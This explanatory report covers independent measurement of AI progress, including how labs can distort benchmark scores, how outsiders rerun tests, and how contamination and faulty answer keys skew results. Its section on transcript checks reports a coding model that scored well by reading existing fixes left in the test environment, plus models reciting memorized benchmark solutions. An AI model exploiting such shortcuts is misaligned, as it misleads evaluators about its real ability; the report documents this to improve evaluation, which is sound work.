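# Measuring AI progress without relying on the labs

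## What counts as an independent measure

Independent measurement of AI progress means estimating what goes into building AI systems, what the systems can do and how much people use them, from evidence that the companies building them do not control. The most capable models come from a few companies, usually called labs, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Labs know more about their models than anyone else does, and they publish much of what they know. They also sell the models and use them to raise money, so they have a financial interest in how their own numbers look.

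Most public numbers are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models, such as several hundred programming problems, each with automatic checks that a correct answer has to pass. When a lab runs a benchmark on its own model and publishes the score, that score is a self-report. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, describe how comparison between models has largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs, where the scores are self-reports. A self-report may well be accurate, but an outsider can't tell from the number alone.

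### Inputs, capability and deployment

People use "AI progress" for three different quantities and slide between them without noticing.

Inputs are the chips, electricity and training compute that a lab uses. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Capability is what the finished model can do. Deployment is who uses it, for what, and how much. Epoch AI divides its research in nearly the same way, into drivers, progress and impacts. It is a donor-funded nonprofit that keeps databases on chips and data centers and runs its own tests of new models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the RAND research organization, separates capability from deployment and adds a later stage, the transformation of society.

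Computing power, capability and usefulness can change separately. A lab can get a more capable model from the same chips by finding a better training method, or double its chips and gain little because its method is poor. Greater capability doesn't always make a model more useful, either. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 randomized trial by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the gap between perceived and measured speed is still a good reason not to infer usefulness from test scores or users' impressions.

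### Independence comes in degrees

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) calls an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgment about methods and findings, and can publish, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources. It also requires that they be able, in practice, to run and repeat the tests and to sustain the work over time. Very few real arrangements meet all these conditions, so it is more useful to ask five questions about any figure: who owns the instrument, who runs it, who pays, who controls access to the model, and who can stop publication.

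When an outside body's name is on a test, it is easy to overlook who owns the test and who paid for it. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, but OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed did not know this, and it was disclosed on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. Among the benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 2025, Baack and colleagues found that 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. The industry share was 64.5% for benchmarks that were new that year and highlighted by Western developers. These figures are only a warning sign, because "industry" includes more than the lab under test.

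Running a test is separate from designing it. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents by several countries' AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. It is unknown whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects, and those that controlled the design but not the computing, money and model access were at most partly independent.

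Money can bias a result even when the fee doesn't depend on the findings. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that an auditor may still expect future work, or continued access, to depend on a favorable report. Other professions partly address this by capping the share of a firm's annual fees that can come from one client, typically at 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay under such a cap, because there are so few labs to audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about evaluators who grow close to a developer's staff or hope to work there, and recommends cooling-off periods.

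Independence also depends on who can stop publication. Brundage and colleagues write that when labs let outsiders see non-public information, they usually do so through private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that labs can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside assessors publishing detailed work after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". Such a review is reasonable, since assessors make mistakes and some details about biological weapons should stay private, but readers cannot tell from the published report whether anything was removed.

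### Three levels of access

An outsider's access to a model can be none at all, the access of an ordinary customer, or privileged access that the lab grants.

Researchers can use satellite images of data centers, customs records and job advertisements without the lab's consent, and the lab has no access to revoke. The drawback is that a satellite image, for example, doesn't show how well the model in the data center writes code.

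Anyone who opens a customer account can put questions to a public model and record the answers. Researchers call this black-box access because the evaluator sees only the inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum an auditor should have, because it yields direct evidence about the actual system and is easy to repeat. But according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the safeguards on a public model can hide what the model can do, and query limits can leave an evaluator with too few answers for a statistically sound result. Customers also cannot test models that a lab uses only internally. Sending test questions to a lab's servers also reveals them to the lab, which is why Brundage and colleagues want labs to promise not to keep such questions or train on them.

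An open-weight model avoids most of these problems. Its developer has published the trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough hardware can download it, run it and examine its internals. Of the 139 releases from 2025 that Baack and colleagues collected, 94 were open-weight and another 10 were fully open-source. However, the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, and most questions about the frontier concern them.

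Privileged access is whatever a lab grants beyond the public product, such as an unreleased version, a version without safeguards, the model's internal workings, documents, or interviews with staff. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for it because many current techniques require access to the model's parameters or the ability to train the model further. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the September 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, supports outside assessment "in appropriate contexts" in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Because the lab grants the access, in practice it also chooses the contexts. An evaluator with more access is therefore usually under more obligation to the lab, and its findings can be better informed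 but less independent than those of a paying customer.

### Distorting a figure without lying

A lab that wants a flattering picture has no need to invent a number. It has at least these options:

- It can choose which results to publish. Baack and colleagues counted 231 benchmarks in the 2025 announcements. Only a single developer used 63.2% of them, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. Some of that scatter is innocent, since a video model and a coding model need different tests, but it leaves little common ground for comparing labs.
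- It can tune for the test. Meta entered a special "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LM Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Meta had optimized that version for conversational style, and Sarma and colleagues note that it differed substantially from the model the public received.
- It can change a definition and keep the name. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks. A May 2026 essay, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, traces how labs reported it. Anthropic ran 489 of the tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gave the model a planning tool; for Claude 4 it ran all 500, removed the tool and turned reasoning off; for Claude Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on. OpenAI used a subset of 477. All of these came out as "SWE-bench Verified" scores, and readers compared them.
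- It can time a release. In November 2025 OpenAI launched a coding model the day after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had led on almost every benchmark. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that OpenAI's self-reported score was on the one test where Gemini had lost to a Claude model. Developers could not yet reach the new model through OpenAI's programming interface, the usual route for a rerun. The coincidence proves no intent. It did mean that the headlines came before most outside checks could.
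- It can leave things out. Many of OpenAI's published results, according to the same essay, lack the number of trials or any account of how the test ran. Brundage and colleagues make the broader point that public information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

Problems with a lab's reported scores often have causes other than bad faith. The essay's writer, who also wrote OpenAI's post on the flaws of SWE-bench Verified, describes the weeks before a launch as chaotic. A team plans ten trials, loses three to an infrastructure fault, and, with everyone else ready to ship, announces an average over five. Outside testers face a milder version of the same problem. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that anyone who runs a test has to choose the wording of the prompt and many other details that can change the score, but an outside tester has less reason to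 make all those choices push the score the same way.

### What makes a measure hard to fudge

A measure is hard to fake if faking it would require altering something physical or altering records held by many unconnected parties. A lab can raise a benchmark score in an afternoon by changing the prompt or giving the model better tools. To fake a data center, it would have to put up a building with cooling equipment and a grid connection. To fake a rise in customer spending, it would need matching changes in the accounts of thousands of separate companies.

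Sarma and colleagues rate the signals that people use to judge the pace of AI, and they give trends in computing power and capital investment their highest mark for robustness. The mark reflects how consistent and independent a signal is, and a robust signal may still predict little. Compute is necessary for capability but not sufficient, and investors can all be wrong at once. A signal that is hard to fake can also mislead, since an analyst can misread a genuine photograph. Hiding capacity tends to be cheaper than faking it, because a lab can look smaller by renting computers under someone else's name but has to build facilities to look bigger.

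### Why one good measure is not enough

If a measure passes every test so far and everyone comes to rely on it, labs have a reason to aim at it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A single hidden flaw in the measure would also mislead everyone at once.

Two successive coding benchmarks have proved unreliable. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI concluded that gains on the test increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training, and advised others to move to a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too. One review judged 27.4% of its 731 public tasks broken, and a panel of software engineers put the share at 34.1%. Some tasks had checks so strict that they rejected correct answers, and others had checks so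 loose that half-finished work passed. On either count, the top models must have been passing some broken tasks, so the 80.3% is hard to interpret. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It deserves credit for publishing both audits, but anyone who had tracked progress by SWE-Bench Pro alone had relied on a faulty measure for months.

The remedy is to use several measures and have several people take them. Brundage and colleagues want a large pool of auditors partly so that no one auditor becomes a single point of failure. Adding more measures does not help much if they share the same faults. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests that twenty benchmarks showing the same trend might be worth about three data points.

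Suppose a lab called Larch announces that use of its assistant tripled over the past year. A sample of company card payments shows that spending on Larch rose by 40%, and building permits and satellite images suggest that the power its computers can draw grew by 50%. Neither figure refutes the announcement, because the card sample misses people who use the free version and the permits miss any computers that Larch rents from others. Still, if use tripled on one and a half times the power, each request now needs about half the electricity it did, assuming the machines are as busy as before. That is possible, but it would be a large improvement, and Larch hasn't mentioned any. An analyst then rereads the announcement and finds in a footnote that "use" now includes every automatic summary that a partner's email program generates. Larch could raise its reported use by changing a definition, but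 it would have needed a second data center and several thousand more paying customers to raise the other two figures to match.

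## How outsiders rerun capability tests

The most direct way to check a developer's reported score is for someone else to rerun the same benchmark under a stated procedure. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight included any evaluation by a third party. Twenty-two reports copied some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports, and in eight the developers reran the rival models under one setup. When a report mixes copied scores with its own, readers can't tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the models and how much from how they were tested.

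### One rerun, step by step

GPQA-Diamond is one of the simplest benchmarks to run. It has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, hard enough that most people outside the field get them wrong. A tester needs the questions, an instruction telling the model how to answer, and access to the model.

The way testers access a model can affect its score. They reach a closed model through the lab's programming interface, but many companies host open-weight models, and Epoch AI found that bugs and instability at these hosts were the largest source of evaluation errors. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives GPQA-Diamond scores for one model, GLM-4.6, read from Epoch's chart: about 80% at the best hosts and below 40% at the worst. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and others rejected requests. In this experiment,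 unlike in its regular testing, Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers, so the low scores reflect the hosts more than GLM-4.6's ability. The developer MiniMax also reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test with a simulated user, between its own interface and the standard one.

The tester then chooses the prompt and the sampling settings, mainly temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. Four popular testing programs word the GPQA-Diamond instruction differently and use default temperatures from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the wording and temperature for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, the score ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch found the differences statistically insignificant and saw similar variation when it kept the implementation the same, so the range is not proof that configuration changes results, though people often cite it as such.

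The prompt sometimes affects a model's score. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used a prompt from the model's Chinese developer, Z.ai, for its math tests. The prompt asked only for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, but the model scored 5–10% lower without it.

A token budget limits how many tokens, which are words and word fragments, a model can read or write. Reasoning models write many tokens before answering. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA-Diamond properly, and some hosts cut it off earlier.

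Tests of agents, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, also need a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps through a task. According to Epoch AI, changing only the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. A tester can give every model the same plain scaffold, which makes the comparison fair but may understate what some models can do. Or they can run each model in the best product available for it, which gets closer to the model's real limit but makes comparison harder. Both methods are valid, but scores from one shouldn't be compared with scores from the other.

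Because a model's answers vary from run to run, testers usually run the whole test several times and average the scores. Taking the model's most common answer to each question across many attempts is a different procedure and can give a higher score.

A model can score below chance under strict scoring rules. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, and one older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% on GPQA-Diamond, where random guessing gets 25%. Other benchmarks use a second model to grade answers, and changing the grader can change the score.

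Next, the tester should check the transcripts for shortcuts. A small model called IQuest-Coder beat much larger ones on SWE-bench, but a developer then noticed that the test environment held each project's full history, including later changes. According to The Decoder, the model was reading the existing fixes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) estimated the effect of such shortcuts by comparing scores with and without them. Removing access to the answers lowered a score on Frontier Science, a test of scientific problems, by 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores in the other four cases were inflated by at least as much. All five faults were already known, so the results show how much a shortcut can inflate a score but not how common shortcuts are.

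The last step is to estimate the uncertainty. For a single run, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 77% on 198 questions, that is 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 6 points either way. Extra runs average out random variation in the model's answers, but they don't remove the uncertainty from having only 198 questions. The formula also accounts only for chance. On 500 programming tasks the standard error is about 2 points, while changing the scaffold can raise or lower the score by 11 points.

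### Most published scores lack their settings

A later tester can repeat these steps only if the first tester recorded the settings. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked what information came with them. For GPT-5, they found 213 results on 118 benchmarks, from 19 organizations. OpenAI itself reported 13% of these. Of the 213 results, 95% lacked a record of the temperature, the limit on output length, or both. Three organizations reported GPT-5 scores on the math benchmark MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, and without the settings nobody can say for certain why they differ.

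GPT-5 is unusual in having so many outside results. Across the whole collection, 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Reuel and colleagues could compare 181 sets of scores across organizations, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developer's entries contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of the missing settings may have been reported but not captured by the database's sources, but outside testers aren't documenting their work well either.

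### What a gap does and doesn't prove

An outsider's score can differ from a lab's because the two ran the test differently. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA-Diamond, but Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Epoch suspects the two tests used different settings but couldn't identify which ones. To show that a lab had exaggerated, an outsider would have to use the same model version, questions, scaffold and budget, and still find the gap.

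Before OpenAI released its o3 model, an executive at the company said it could score over 25% on the FrontierMath benchmark with aggressive use of computing power. Epoch tested the released model and got about 10%. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, the 25% probably came from a version that used more computing power, Epoch had used a newer edition of the test, and OpenAI's original results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The gap therefore doesn't show that OpenAI lied, but the publicized score was probably for a version that customers couldn't buy.

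SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), one of the broadest comparisons, matched 194 pairs of scores, each with one from the developer and one from an independent tester. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 6.6. The gap did not differ significantly between US and Chinese labs.

I would not lean hard on the 5.0.

*About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) says that the comparison comes from a fellowship project and that only 15 benchmarks had enough overlapping data. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that a language model matched the names of models and tests across three databases, and that the grading scheme allows for pairs with uncertain or different test methods. The project's own audit listed 27 problems. The same page presents a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which doesn't fit with the average of 5.0. The distribution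 is skewed, so a minority of large gaps may be pulling the average up. Most of the developers' figures came from LLM Stats, a site that compiles them, which also listed GPT-5 at 84.7% on MATH-500. If the site recorded a score incorrectly, the error would look just like a disagreement between a lab and an outsider.

Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA-Diamond score with its own. No pair of scores differed significantly. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers themselves, and those averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, a gap that could be due to chance. But the standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the comparison would probably have missed a modest exaggeration by any one lab.

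The two results can both be right. GPQA-Diamond leaves a tester few choices to make, while some other benchmarks leave many, so larger gaps on those would not be surprising. Together, the results suggest that outsiders can usually reproduce labs' scores on simple public tests, and that labs' scores on complicated ones tend to be somewhat high, though nobody has separated the reasons. Even when an outsider's score matches the lab's, both will be too high if the model saw the questions in training.

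### How three organizations run their tests

Epoch AI runs its own tests with Inspect, an open-source testing program. It leaves each model at its default temperature, adds no background instructions, and runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond. It publishes the code and, for most tests, full logs of what the model wrote, behind a check that blocks bots that collect training data. Skeptics can therefore look up individual answers. Epoch's site also lists scores from other organizations, which it hasn't checked as closely.

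Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models for their users, covers many more models. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, used a snapshot of the company's data with 605 model configurations and 14 benchmarks, which contained 64.2% of the possible scores. They also collected developer-reported scores for 354 configurations on 148 benchmarks, which contained only 10.3%. An outsider who runs the same short list of tests on every model produces far more scores that readers can compare.

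CAISI has the most controlled method of the three. It downloads open-weight models and runs them on servers it controls, with the developer's recommended settings. It first reproduces one or two of the developer's published scores to catch mistakes in its own setup before they lower the model's score. It then gives every model the same agent scaffold and a fixed budget of weighted tokens. CAISI counts each output token in full, each distinct input token at 23%, and all input tokens, including repeats, at 2%.

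Suppose an agent writes 150,000 tokens while fixing a bug and reads 400,000 distinct tokens of code. The scaffold sends the whole conversation at every step, so the total input reaches 10 million tokens. The weighted count is 150,000 for the output, 92,000 for the distinct input and 200,000 for the total input. That adds up to 442,000, within the 500,000 that CAISI allows for a SWE-bench Verified task. Repeated input makes up most of the raw count but less than half of the weighted count.

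A fixed budget stops one model from winning just because the tester spent more on it, but it also penalizes models that would keep improving with more tokens. Costa (2026) notes in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that fixed budgets can understate what systems can do or change how they rank. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and budget.

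CAISI also uses held-out tests, whose questions it keeps from developers. In one of these, PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and hidden checks test the result. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) committed to its list of benchmarks in advance. V4 looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but was about eight months behind on CAISI's list. It trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public SWE-bench Verified (74% against 81%) and by 34 on PortBench (44% against 78%). Developers tuning for public tests would produce this pattern, but PortBench is also harder, and a harder test can spread models further apart.

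CAISI also has weaknesses. It is part of a government that competes with China over AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's results show the gap between US and Chinese models widening, while Artificial Analysis's results show it holding roughly steady. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench to settle the disagreement. CAISI also ran its capability tests on the leading closed models with some safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers couldn't reproduce those scores exactly.

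### The cost of testing

Reasoning models made testing expensive because they write much more text. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that in early 2025 Artificial Analysis paid $109 to run seven benchmarks on GPT-4o and $2,767 to run them on o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, which wrote eight times as many tokens at a higher price per token.

Testing agents costs more because they work through a task in many steps. CAISI's budget for SWE-bench Verified allows 500,000 weighted tokens for each of 489 tasks, or about 245 million in all. At the May 2026 output price of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheap model at $3.48 per million tokens, one full pass would cost roughly $850. Sixteen passes, the number Epoch uses for GPQA-Diamond, would cost about $13,600.

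Longer tasks limit testers to few attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke into a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and only more attempts would narrow the range. Their cost is hard to estimate from the token count alone. Ten attempts could use up to a billion tokens, which at DeepSeek's prices would cost about $3,500 if the model wrote them all and about $15 if it only reread stored input.

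### Which model is answering?

A lab could replace a closed model, compress it to save money or change its hidden instructions, all without changing the model's name. Some labs offer dated versions, such as gpt-4-0613, which testers should use where available. But testers still have to take the lab's word that a dated version hasn't changed.

To check whether an AI system has changed, a tester can send it the same 100 prompts, 20 times each, in March and again in June, and measure how much the two sets of answers differ. The tester then randomly shuffles the March and June labels among each prompt's answers, measures the difference again, and repeats this several thousand times. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, something behind the interface has probably changed.

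Comparing the wording of the answers as well as their accuracy helps testers detect changes. A tester needs roughly 1,100 independent answers on each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level. A change in wording may be detectable with fewer answers, and it can reveal a new model that is equally accurate. The test can't identify the cause of a change, which might be a new model, a compressed copy or an edited instruction. It also fails if the lab recognizes the test prompts and sends them to the old model.

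Anyone who doubts that a hosting company is serving an open-weight model faithfully can run the published model locally and compare the answers. Epoch AI notes, however, that methods for detecting compression require a correct local setup, knowledge of the host's software, and control over settings that not every host exposes. CAISI chose to test a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai itself appeared to serve that version to users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that compression had not seriously hurt the model's performance.

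The downloaded file of an open-weight model stays the same for as long as someone keeps a copy. A tester can run it again in five years, on a benchmark that doesn't exist yet, without an account or the developer's permission, though differences in software can move a score slightly. A lab can withdraw a closed model at any time, and after that nobody outside the lab can check its old scores.

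## How test scores mislead, and which tests resist it

An outsider can run a test correctly and still misjudge a model. The lab may have published only the best of many versions, the benchmark's sponsor may have seen the questions, or the model may have been trained on the answers. Sometimes the answer key is wrong. More careful testing doesn't fix a leaked question or a bad key, so it helps to know how each problem arises and how much it can change a score.

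### The best of many versions

In April 2025, the "experimental" version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked second on the voting leaderboard LM Arena. The standard version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LM Arena released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LM Arena's correction for style lowered that version only from second to fifth, so it probably missed part of what the tuning had gained.

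The drop to 32nd looks worse than it was, because scores on the leaderboard are often so close that losing a few points drops a model many places. LM Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model. Meta denied a separate accusation, that it had trained on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. But LeCun is not a first-hand witness. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he has had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

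Meta also tested private variants on LM Arena before launching Llama 4, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 of them. LM Arena allowed private testing and didn't require developers to publish every score.

Publishing only the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical. Suppose a lab enters ten copies of one model whose true score is 1,200, and the voting gives each copy's score a standard error of 11 points. The ten scores will average about 1,200, but the highest will average about 1,217, which is 1.54 standard errors above the true score. With 27 copies, the highest will average about 1,222, which is 2.0 standard errors above it.

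The 11-point figure is realistic. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the developer Cohere, under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each give or take roughly 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. LM Arena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the two ranges overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, and it is why a lab misleads people when it publishes only the higher score.

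Real variants also differ in quality. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 11 points too, the observed scores will have a standard deviation of about 15.6, and the best of ten will appear 24 points above the average. On average, half of that lead is luck, which disappears as new votes come in after release, and the other half is a real advantage with LM Arena's voters.

The two sides disagree about how much of the gain is luck. LM Arena puts it at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested much more, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LM Arena points out that the simulation's results depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily, and its argument is the stronger one. Both sides have a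 stake in the dispute, since many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LM Arena was defending its own policy.

The real half of the lead matters more for measuring capability. Private testing gives a lab more chances to find a model that voters prefer, but that model may not be better at anything else. LM Arena says that helping developers find their best models is good. Private testing also gives the lab more of the voters' prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on such data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LM Arena replies that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

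LM Arena planned to mark a score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, so a lab could test ten and avoid the label.

### When the sponsor holds the answers

The concern with FrontierMath is that OpenAI, which paid for it, has most of the solutions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the solutions to all but 50, for which it receives only the questions. Epoch can test any model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

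Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, and OpenAI agreed before announcing o3. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch accepts that it should have been more open with them.

Epoch said in the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. A commenter advised Epoch to get the agreement in writing. Even a lab that kept such a promise could use the problems to choose between versions of a model, or commission similar ones to train on, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

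There is little sign that OpenAI gained much from its access. The released o3 scored only about 10% in Epoch's test. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone from Epoch said they had read the reasoning from a high-scoring run of a smaller model, o3-mini. The reasoning was extremely long, and the model repeatedly caught its own mistakes, which it would have little need to do if it were repeating memorized answers. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score, and Anthropic doesn't have the access OpenAI has.

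That still leaves room for a modest boost to OpenAI's own scores. One way to check is to compare a model's results on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI holds with its results on the other 50. If a model gets 40% on the 250 and 30% on the 50, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the 10-point gap could easily be chance. A gap of about 14 points would make chance unlikely, but the 50 problems might still just be harder.

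### Answers in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can happen by accident. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from bugs that programmers fixed in 12 public Python projects. Many labs train on public code, which includes those fixes.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes a check for contamination. For each task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the problem and the original fix, and 15 turns to try to get details of them out of another model. The models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini described the bug and the fix, down to the line numbers, when given only a task's ID. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks affected, so it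 is unclear how much memorization raised the models' scores.

Memory helps most when a task is faulty. In one task, the hidden checks required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description never mentioned, so a good programmer working only from the description would probably have failed. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had such a parameter. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI considered them almost impossible.

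OpenAI also had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. A model that worked only from the descriptions might therefore score no higher than about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Above about 84%, a rising score could reflect better recall as easily as better programming.

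Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data for test questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) notes that even audits that look for matching stretches of text require partial knowledge of that data.

Anyone with a customer account can question a model the way OpenAI did, but only a positive result is informative, because a model may benefit from an answer it can't recite.

### Wrong answer keys

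In May 2026 Epoch announced on its page for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board but the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest problems.

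Models can keep their order despite this many errors. Suppose two models can solve 80% and 60% of the problems, but correct answers to 42% of the problems are marked wrong. If the errors affect both models equally, their scores drop to about 46% and 35%. The better model still leads, but the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12. A model that solved every problem would score only 58%, so anyone watching scores level off near there might conclude that progress had stalled.

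Stanford University (2025) warns that flawed test questions can favor weak models and penalize better ones. For instance, if the answer key is wrong, a model that has memorized it gets credit where a model that works out the right answer is marked wrong.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged issues serious enough to make a task unsolvable in 25.7% of them. The share was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety and alignment, where grading is often more complicated. Removing the flagged tasks changed model rankings and raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%.

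The 25.7% is a rough figure, because the AI auditor makes mistakes too. It found 14 of the 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently fixed. On a scientific benchmark, only 41% of its findings clearly matched a known error, although the list of known errors may have been incomplete. An auditor that can't work out how to solve a hard task may also mark it as impossible. Removing such tasks would raise scores even if the tasks were sound.

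### Three defenses

Held-out questions are the most direct protection against contamination. Their main weakness is that secrecy also excludes people who might find mistakes. FrontierMath's errors lasted 19 months, perhaps partly because few people could see the problems. A lab can still enter many versions of a model and publish the best, and it sees the questions whenever someone tests a model on its servers.

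Another defense is to replace the questions regularly. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month, and tests that generate questions as they run. But changing the questions makes scores harder to compare. If a model scores 60% in March and its successor scores 65% in June, the June questions may have been easier. Testers can check by running the same downloaded open-weight model on both sets. New questions also get less time for review, and a model can learn the pattern behind questions that a program generates.

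Public audits catch errors that a benchmark's creators missed. Epoch AI launched an audit program, Benchmark Reviews, in October 2026 to be a consistent source of information on benchmark quality (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch also builds benchmarks, including one with funding from OpenAI, so someone else should review Epoch's own benchmarks.

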